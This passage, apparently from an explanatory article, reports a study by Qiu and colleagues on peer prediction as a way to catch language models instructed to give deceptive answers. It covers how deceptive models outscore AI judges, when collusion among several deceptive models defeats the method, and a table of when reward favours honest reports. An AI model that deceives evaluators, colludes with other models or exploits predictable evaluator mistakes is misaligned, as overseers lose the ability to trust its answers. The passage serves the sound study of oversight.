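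Peer prediction also separated honest from deceptive answers better as the answering models grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer because it can't solve the question itself, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

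Detecting instructed lies is different from detecting errors. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters but −0.16 for one with 7 billion. For an AI judge with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.24. When averaged by subject, peer-prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56), the category that includes the brain question.

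The result also depends on the other models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four answering models, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers generally still scored higher, even when three models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say that preventing models from colluding remains an open problem. And if every model's honest answer repeats the brain myth, peer prediction gives none of them an incentive to deny it.

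The table shows how a model can maximize its expected reward under each kind of evaluator. The row on random mistakes covers mistakes that are equally common whichever answer is true.

| What the evaluator knows | Is it best to give the plain answer the model believes? | Is it best to state the probability the model believes? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, and she puts truth first | Yes | No, if she picks the report closer to the truth; yes, if the fitted reward is a proper scoring rule |
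| The answer, but agreement or style also counts | Only if the model is sure enough | No |
| The answer most of the time, with random mistakes | Yes | Only under a proper scoring rule that corrects for the error rate |
| The answer most of the time, with mistakes the model can predict | No, where it predicts a mistake | No |
| Nothing that distinguishes a true answer from a false one | No | No |
| The consequences, real or simulated | Yes, if they reveal the fact and the model can't predict errors in them | Only under a proper scoring rule, on the same conditions |
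| How the models' answers are related, but not the fact (peer prediction) | Yes, if the other models are honest and all share a prior | Yes, on the same conditions |
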